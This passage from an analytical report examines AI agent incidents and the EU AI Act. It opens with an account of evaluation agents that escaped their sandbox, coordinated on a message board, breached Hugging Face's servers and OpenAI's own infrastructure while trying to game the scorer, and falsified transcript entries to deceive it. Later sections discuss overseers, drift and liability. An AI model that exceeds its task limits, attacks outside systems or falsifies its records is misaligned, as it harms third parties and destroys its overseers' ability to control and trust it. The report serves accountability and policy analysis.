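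OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to its records. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

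The agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Many had already got the answer to their task by cheating, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI says its scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. This was specification gaming on a large scale, and it harmed an outside company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's technical account, that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

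Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to join. Another paused over the same concern, then took another agent's "GO" on the board as authorisation and continued. A permission checker can likewise mistake delegated instructions for authorisation.

#### Which controls failed

The sandbox failed first. OpenAI had tested it, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a shared service that the sandbox let them use to install software. OpenAI had also run these evaluations without safeguards that it applies to its products, including Auto-review and the monitors that read models' reasoning.

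In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to Axios, a security tool raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. Engineers rebuilt the affected service and restarted the evaluations, and the leaders of that repair did not know about the earlier observations. OpenAI detected the wider intrusion only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an attack. A monitoring system had produced useful data, but it did not reach someone with the knowledge and authority to stop the work.

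OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly, and it now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during training and evaluations that involve tool use. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule is probably the easiest of the changes to apply elsewhere, because staff know in advance what to do when they are unsure.

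#### How far the accounts can be trusted

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company knew about this incident when it improved the monitors, so the estimate may be weak evidence of how well they would detect a different kind of attack.

The outside investigation also has limits. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they spent only six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted their analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. Information about the missed warnings in May and June, and about the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, therefore comes mainly from the company's own account. OpenAI could also remove non-public information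 from the investigators' report, although the investigators say the text notes any important removal.

Investigators found that agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. The falsifications were small, and in the cases the investigators examined, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Still, an investigator who relied only on those transcripts would have reached some wrong conclusions, which supports keeping a second, independent record.

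Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California sued the company on 16 November 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim about interference with rights that a community shares. Both are much older than SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and neither was written with AI in mind.

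Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has since published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

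The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, a researcher who counted public disclosures would have found about a third of the company's cases. Part of the difference could come from how each side defines an incident, which is another reason to be careful with totals.

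California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

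The EU's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Anthropic case concerns a Claude model that reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

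By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. A company could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. However, the AI Act exempts research activities, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers these tests.

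## Where technical measures fall short of the law

A company could limit its agent's permissions, check every action, and keep a log that nobody can secretly edit, and still break the EU AI Act. Engineers can meet some of the Act's duties in software, but others require a person to make a judgement, or an organisation to do work that software can only support.

### The duties one by one

The table compares the measures with the main duties for a high-risk system such as the recruitment agent. "Meets" means good engineering can satisfy most of the duty, and "helps" means people still have to do an essential part of it.

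| Duty | Technical measures | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and evaluate risks (Article 9) | Risk classes, tests, data from use | Helps |
| Reduce risks through design (Article 9) | Narrow permissions, sandboxes, recoverable deletion | Meets for harmful actions, but not for unequal treatment |
| Judge the residual risk acceptable (Article 9) | Measured error rates, risk budgets | Helps |
| Test against thresholds set in advance (Article 9) | Test sets, live reruns | Meets, once someone has chosen the thresholds |
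| Examine data for bias (Article 10) | Comparisons between groups | Helps |
| Record events (Article 12) | Structured logs, hash chains, a second record | Meets |
| Enable people to oversee the system (Article 14) | Permission prompts, stop controls, permission checkers | Helps |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Tests, backups | Helps |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Limits outside the model | Meets in large part |
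| Quality management and conformity assessment (Articles 17 and 43) | None | Untouched |
| Follow instructions, monitor and suspend use (Article 26) | Locked settings, alerts, stop controls | Helps |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | None | Untouched |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Automatic notices | Meets |
| Monitor after launch (Article 72) | Logs, drift tests | Helps |
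| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Alerts, logs | Helps |

Technical measures do best on logging. Software can record each action, protect the record and compare it with a second source. Nannini and colleagues hold that the log should also show why the agent dropped one plan for another. No log can be guaranteed to show this. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites research showing that a model's written explanation may not match the reasoning that shaped its behaviour.

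Accuracy is harder because it assumes there is a correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. For the recruitment agent, a vendor might measure accuracy against past hiring decisions, but an agent that matched those decisions perfectly would repeat the prejudices in them.

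The backups and fail-safe plans that Article 15 mentions for robustness deal with technical faults, not with bad decisions by a working agent. When Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop, no component broke. The agent found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked.

### A disparity that no single action reveals

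Suppose an employer's recruitment agent screens 1,000 applications, 500 from each of two ethnic groups. It shortlists 100 people (20%) from one group and 60 (12%) from the other, and writes each decision separately to the applicant database. Each write changes a single record, follows the recruiter's request and is easy to reverse, so a permission checker would have no reason to block it.

The gap is unlikely to be chance. If the agent were equally likely to shortlist people from either group, a gap this large would appear less than one time in a thousand. But because the problem lies in the overall pattern, nobody could identify 40 particular writes as the wrong ones.

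A small employer might never detect the same tendency. If it shortlisted 20 of 100 applicants from one group and 12 of 100 from the other, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The vendor could pool results from many customers, which is a good reason for its monitoring plan to require those results.

The gap also does not prove discrimination. The post may require a licence that more people in the first group hold. Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking criterion that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Software can calculate the gap, but someone has to decide whether the licence is necessary for the job.

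Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after discovering that it ranked CVs lower if they mentioned women's activities. An agent that manages the whole hiring process has more opportunities to introduce this kind of bias, since it may also choose how to check candidates' credentials.

A useful safeguard would compare the groups after each batch and hold the rejection emails until a person had examined any large gap. This would require data on each applicant's group. The amended Act permits the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias under certain conditions. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this permission assumes a short test, after which the provider deletes the data, but an agent that changes over time needs repeated tests.

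Technical records can also reveal a change of use. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. The software is the same, but its use is now high-risk. A harness could flag the new connection and require a legal review before the agent reads any CVs. It would be less likely to detect the change if a recruiter pasted the CVs into the prompt.

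### Who decides that the risk is acceptable

Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". A risk score can inform this judgement, but people choose its weights and threshold. If a vendor's software approves every action that scores below 30, someone at the vendor has decided that the risk below that score is acceptable.

Even an exact count of errors would not show whether the agent's risk is acceptable. Suppose tests show that the agent wrongly rejects six of every 400 applicants, while experienced recruiters wrongly reject ten. The vendor might argue that the agent is acceptable because it improves on current practice. But recruiters differ, so an applicant wrongly rejected by one company may succeed at another. If 50 companies use the same agent, it may reject an applicant with an unusual career at all of them. A reasonable person could therefore accept the recruiters'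 ten scattered errors but not six that always fall on the same kind of applicant.

The technical standards also leave this decision to the provider. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the relevant standard offers metrics for accuracy but doesn't set the level a system must reach before it can be sold. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the product's compliance, and it cannot pass that responsibility to the software that calculated the score.

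Nannini and colleagues similarly distinguish permission, meaning whether a policy allows an action, from authority, meaning who in the organisation may accept the consequences. Software can check permission. They argue that current products for managing AI either document whole systems or block forbidden actions, and that none sends a doubtful action to the person accountable for it and records that person's decision. Such a product would improve the evidence, though the quality of the decision would still depend on the person.

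### Whether an automatic checker can count as oversight

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them. A permission checker is software, so even one that performs well cannot be the overseer.

A checker can still be part of a lawful design. The article does not require a person to approve each action, and it qualifies its requirements with the words "appropriate and proportionate". Nannini and colleagues conclude that whether an action needs prior approval depends on the residual risk. Under this reading, a checker could decide on individual database changes while a recruiter reviews the results, overrides mistakes and can stop the agent. Rejection emails cannot be taken back, so a later review would not be enough if it left an unacceptable risk.

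Article 14 requires human oversight but lets the provider use an automated checker as well, and the duty to reduce risk under Article 9 may well require one. Human oversight was the weaker safeguard in Anthropic's experiment, where auto mode blocked most of the dangerous commands and human testers approved most of them. But a person can do things that the checker was not built for. The recruiter can notice that a shortlist looks odd, ask whether the cut-off score makes sense, or decide that this post needs no agent at all.

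The case for a human overseer is therefore strongest for decisions about the agent's task. It is weakest when a provider uses people only to click through permission prompts, because people are worst at quick decisions about single commands.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that even a well-placed overseer can control an agent. An automatic kill switch works only for events that its designers anticipated, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. A person can press a stop button when something unanticipated happens, but they have to notice the trouble in time.

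Stopping everything is also expensive, which tempts companies to ask for less oversight. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on a disputed action. If a recruiter questions one rejection, the agent would hold that applicant's email and keep reading the other CVs. It would have to reassess the paused steps before resuming them, because the facts may have changed.

### Overseers who approve nearly everything

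A person who approves almost every request satisfies Article 14 on paper. But the article requires oversight to be effective, which depends on what that person would refuse, and the approval rate alone does not show this.

A provider could test this by adding known mistakes. Suppose it inserts 20 wrongful rejections into ordinary batches during a trial, and recruiters catch three. If the agent makes six such mistakes in 400 applications, recruiters who perform at that level will miss about five, while recruiters who catch 16 of the 20 will miss about one. A provider that found its recruiters caught only three and kept the same design would have trouble claiming that people can oversee the agent effectively.

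Reviewers need enough time as well as attention. If the agent proposes 340 rejections and the employer gives a recruiter one hour to approve them, she has less than 11 seconds for each. At two minutes each, the work would take more than 11 hours. Before launch, the provider can calculate how much time the review needs, and it should state this in the instructions.

Human approval has limits even when the reviewer is careful. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the steps before a request may already contain a violation, and that an attacker can reach the approval point through a series of harmless-looking actions. They treat human approval as one step a policy can require, rather than as a system of governance. This fits Article 14 fairly well, since the policy determines when to ask for approval and what the reviewer needs to know.

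#### The overseer as a place to put the blame

In a legal analysis of Article 14 cited by Nannini and colleagues, Fink warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for failures she could not realistically prevent. The company then has less reason to invest in other safeguards. The recruiter with 11 seconds per rejection is an example. If an applicant complains, the log will show that she approved the rejection.

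The Act places the duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. The employer must ensure that its overseer has competence, training, authority and support. If the overseer lacked these, their signature is evidence against the employer. Inside the company, however, a manager can still blame the recruiter whose name is in the log.

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, argues that the Act requires someone who can override the system, while companies' systems penalise the person who does so. Her article is an opinion piece and offers no measurements, but the incentive is easy to recognise. If an employer rates recruiters by how fast they fill posts, each override counts against them. The employer could protect them by leaving overrides out of performance reviews, but no feature of the agent can make that change.

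### When drift becomes a substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. In ordinary software, a change that might qualify is usually an update with a date and a version number, but an agent can change without an update.

Nannini and colleagues separate three cases. If the recruitment agent chooses among documented tools, or uses what it has read during the current task, the provider could foresee and test the variation in its behaviour, so it is not a modification. If the agent retrains itself on recruiters' decisions, the change may be a substantial modification unless the provider planned and tested it. The hardest case is slow drift, such as when notes in the agent's memory gradually make it stricter about gaps in employment.

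Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, also observes that the definition treats modifications as separate events. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, treats them the same way. Its test for software has three parts: whether an update changed the product in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, whether the hazard changed or the risk rose, and whether the changed product then became available. Each part is hard to apply to an agent's memory that grows by a few notes a day.

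Article 43 of the Act offers a partial solution by exempting from reassessment changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment. The vendor could state that, on a fixed set of 200 test CVs, memory may change the number of rejections by at most five and widen the gap between groups by no more than a set amount. A rise from 120 rejections to 138 would then fall outside the plan and trigger a reassessment. Whether drift within such limits counts as "foreseen" is still an open legal question, since the vendor knows how far the agent may move but not in which direction.

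A vendor can use this approach only if it can trace the drift. Without snapshots of the agent's memory, tools and policy, it cannot tell normal variation from a lasting change. It then cannot show that the agent on the market still matches the one it assessed, and so cannot show that the agent still meets the accuracy, oversight and monitoring requirements. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on the EU market.

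The paper dates from April 2026 and describes the requirements as already binding. After the delay, its conclusion applies to recruitment agents from December 2027. The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because a vendor can prevent much of the drift by turning off long-term memory, fixing the model and tool versions, and treating every change as a new release. The agent would then learn nothing from recruiters' corrections between releases, and some customers will think that loss outweighs the benefit.

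Responsibility is less clear when the drift comes from the employer's use. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. If the agent's memory consists of corrections by the employer's recruiters, the employer might have become the provider without anyone deciding to modify the agent. The Act instructs the Commission to publish guidance on substantial modification, but as of April 2026 the Commission had no deadline.

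### Tools and permissions that the deployer chooses

The deployer makes many of the choices that determine what an agent can damage. Surapani and colleagues describe the operator or deployer as the organisation that selects the models and tools, sets the policies and supplies the credentials. Gardhouse and colleagues find it concerning that the Act places comparatively light duties on deployers, who have perhaps the most control over an agent in use.

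If an employer connects the recruitment agent to a tool that searches applicants' social media accounts, the agent may learn about someone's religion or pregnancy, although the vendor tested it only on CVs. Article 9 limits the vendor's task to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or information, and the vendor cannot test every tool that a customer might add. With ten tools, there are a million possible sequences of six tool calls, and an eleventh tool raises that to about 1.8 million.

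The vendor can narrow this gap by shipping the agent with a closed list of tools and blocking all others. Its risk assessment then describes the product that customers actually use. An employer who gets around the list breaks the instructions, and may become the provider if the change is substantial. But a vendor cannot close the list if its product's selling point is that customers can connect any tool.

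Some agents also find new tools while they work. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers, but as Nannini and colleagues point out, the provider cannot have one with a supplier that the agent discovers at runtime. The supplier has few duties of its own, because the Act does not treat the maker of an ordinary tool as the provider of an AI system or model. A harness that admits only tools from suppliers under contract would solve the legal problem, but the agent could no longer use new suppliers it finds while working.

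Employers and vendors also lack information they need. According to Nugteren, an employer has no standard way to specify, before buying an agent, how it should coordinate with the employer's other automated systems or what it should log. The vendor relies on the company that trained the model for information about it, and that company may say only that the model performs well on most tasks and has some limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues find few procedures in the Act for demanding more detail. The 2026 amendment helps an employer that becomes the provider of someone else's system, but only if the original provider has not ruled out that use.

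Gardhouse and colleagues go further and argue that deployers do not have to carry out the oversight measures a provider specifies. That reading seems too lenient. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, and Article 26 mentions their freedom to organise their own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures, which suggests that the drafters expected them to implement those measures. Still, the duty to follow instructions is weak when the instructions are vague.

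### Work that only an organisation can do

Quality management covers how a provider runs its business, including who approves a design, who handles complaints, and how staff learn of a change to the product. In conformity assessment, a provider shows that its product meets the requirements. For an AI agent used in recruitment, this is mostly paperwork, because the provider checks its own system, compiles the documentation, signs the declaration and registers the product. Good logs and test results make the assessment easier, but a provider that had them would still fail if no one were in charge of complaints.

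Engineers can start by supplying the complete inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend, which covers an agent's external actions, the data it touches, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For each tool, the provider asks whether it processes personal data, interacts with a connected device, publishes on a platform or operates in a regulated sector. The answers show which other EU laws apply. Software can list the tools, but it may not detect that a calendar entry called "medical" discloses something about an applicant's health.

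A fundamental rights impact assessment requires a deployer to describe who is likely to be affected, which specific harms they face and what the deployer will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. The duty covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and the use of AI for credit scoring and some insurance. A town council that uses the recruitment agent must make the assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same agent on ten times as many applicants does not have to, even though its applicants have the same rights. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the assessment happens once or at intervals, although an agent may change in the meantime.

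Software can help detect incidents for reporting, but people have to decide whether the agent probably caused the harm. This can be hard when several agents worked on the task. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failure logs and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. Newer models may do better, but a provider with 15 days to report cannot count on a clear answer. It should report a reasonable suspicion and continue the investigation.

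The model's developer and the agent's vendor may also report to different authorities. Each describes what its own logs contain, so the interaction that caused the harm may appear in neither report. An alert achieves little unless someone acts on it, as OpenAI found when its staff let an evaluation continue after a security warning.

### Agents and tests outside the main duties

Most agents are not high-risk, so most of the duties in the table do not apply to them. The operations agent is still subject to the Act's bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, and to the transparency rules in Article 50, which require a provider to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. According to Nugteren, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 apply this requirement to agents' actions as well as their messages. If a provider cannot tell whether an agent will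 deal with a person or a machine, the agent has to identify itself wherever contact with a person is likely.

Other safety laws do not fill the gap. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe, but Nannini and colleagues conclude that it probably does not cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act covers such software but regulates only its security against attack and manipulation. An agent can be secure in this sense and still delete the wrong folder because it misunderstood a name. For agents of this kind, no EU law requires the maker to show before launch that normal use will not harm people. People who are harmed may have claims afterwards, within the limits of liability and contract law.

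Companies can adopt the same measures voluntarily, and those with valuable data have good reasons to. They have less incentive when the harm falls on people outside the company.

#### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The boundary is fairly clear for the recruitment agent. A vendor may test a prototype on last year's CVs without meeting the high-risk requirements, but the exemption no longer covers the test if the prototype ranks people who are currently applying.

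The boundary is less clear for OpenAI's evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The company could argue that it was testing models inside a closed environment. The Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody intended the agents to leave the test environment. If this argument is right, an evaluation remains exempt even when it damages another company's servers.

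The counter-argument starts from Article 55, which, as Gardhouse and colleagues quote it, requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from a model's development, sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption would also fit poorly if a model in the evaluation was already on sale. For the largest developers, the counter-argument seems the stronger reading, but no court has decided the question. It does not cover a small company that tests an agent on a less capable model, because Article 55 does not apply to that company.

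The Act regulates the results of testing more closely than how providers carry it out. Article 9 requires a provider to test a high-risk system before launch but does not specify how to isolate the test.

### Does the Act fit agents?

The European Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently, but explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually also has an interface, which makes it an AI system. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), in which "AI brokers" means AI agents and "RIA" means the AI Act, dates this clarification to May 2026. Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* also reports that agents need no category of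 their own.

Kaptein and colleagues wrote their example policies with the Act in mind, and they regard runtime monitoring against a risk budget as a way to carry out Article 9. Their case is convincing for duties that can be written as rules about a sequence of actions, such as requiring approval before an agent sends an external email. It is less convincing for duties about outcomes across many people or about who is accountable for a decision.

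The critics accept that the Act applies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its problem is "regulatory fit", because it assumes that a provider can assess a bounded product at a fixed time and that each risk belongs to a known actor. Nannini and colleagues trace the same assumption to the EU's general product law, which was designed for things like toys and pressure vessels. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to shift towards the software that coordinates several agents.

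The critics' best evidence comes from interaction between agents. Nugteren cites research from 2024 in which two models produced vulnerable software in under 3% of cases when they worked separately and in 43% when someone combined them. Each provider could have tested its own model thoroughly and found very few vulnerabilities. If the models belong to different companies, neither company has a clear duty to test them together.

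Both sides can be right, because the law fits some agents better than others. A recruitment agent with one purpose, a fixed list of tools and no long-term memory resembles the products the drafters had in mind, and a careful vendor could probably meet its duties. An office agent that finds its own tools, remembers everything and works with other companies' agents is unlike those products.

Some of these arguments predate the 2026 amendment, which delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months. Kaptein and colleagues wrote in March and Nannini and colleagues in April, when the duties were still due to begin that August. The deadlines they give are out of date, but their arguments about paths, drift and tools do not depend on them. Gardhouse and colleagues revised their article after the legislators had approved the delay, and they acknowledge that the new duty to help a later provider solves part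 of the information problem. The delay also gives the Commission time to publish the missing guidance.

Critics disagree about the remedy. One proposal that Nugteren discusses would classify any highly autonomous agent as high-risk, whatever its use. That would cover the operations agent, but also an agent that only searches a library catalogue. Nugteren therefore suggests also considering an agent's tools and whether it can act without a new request. Spain's data protection authority already uses a similar test, under which an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The recruitment agent combines all three, since it reads CVs from strangers, holds their personal data and rejects applicants.

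Gardhouse and colleagues emphasize regulators' capacity more than new legal wording. In late 2025, the AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work and offered senior technical specialists between $52,000 and $109,000 a year. METR, which focuses on agent risks, had about 30 staff and paid between $200,000 and $340,000 for technical roles. An authority that cannot hire people who understand an agent's permissions and logs will struggle to question a provider's claim that the residual risk is acceptable.
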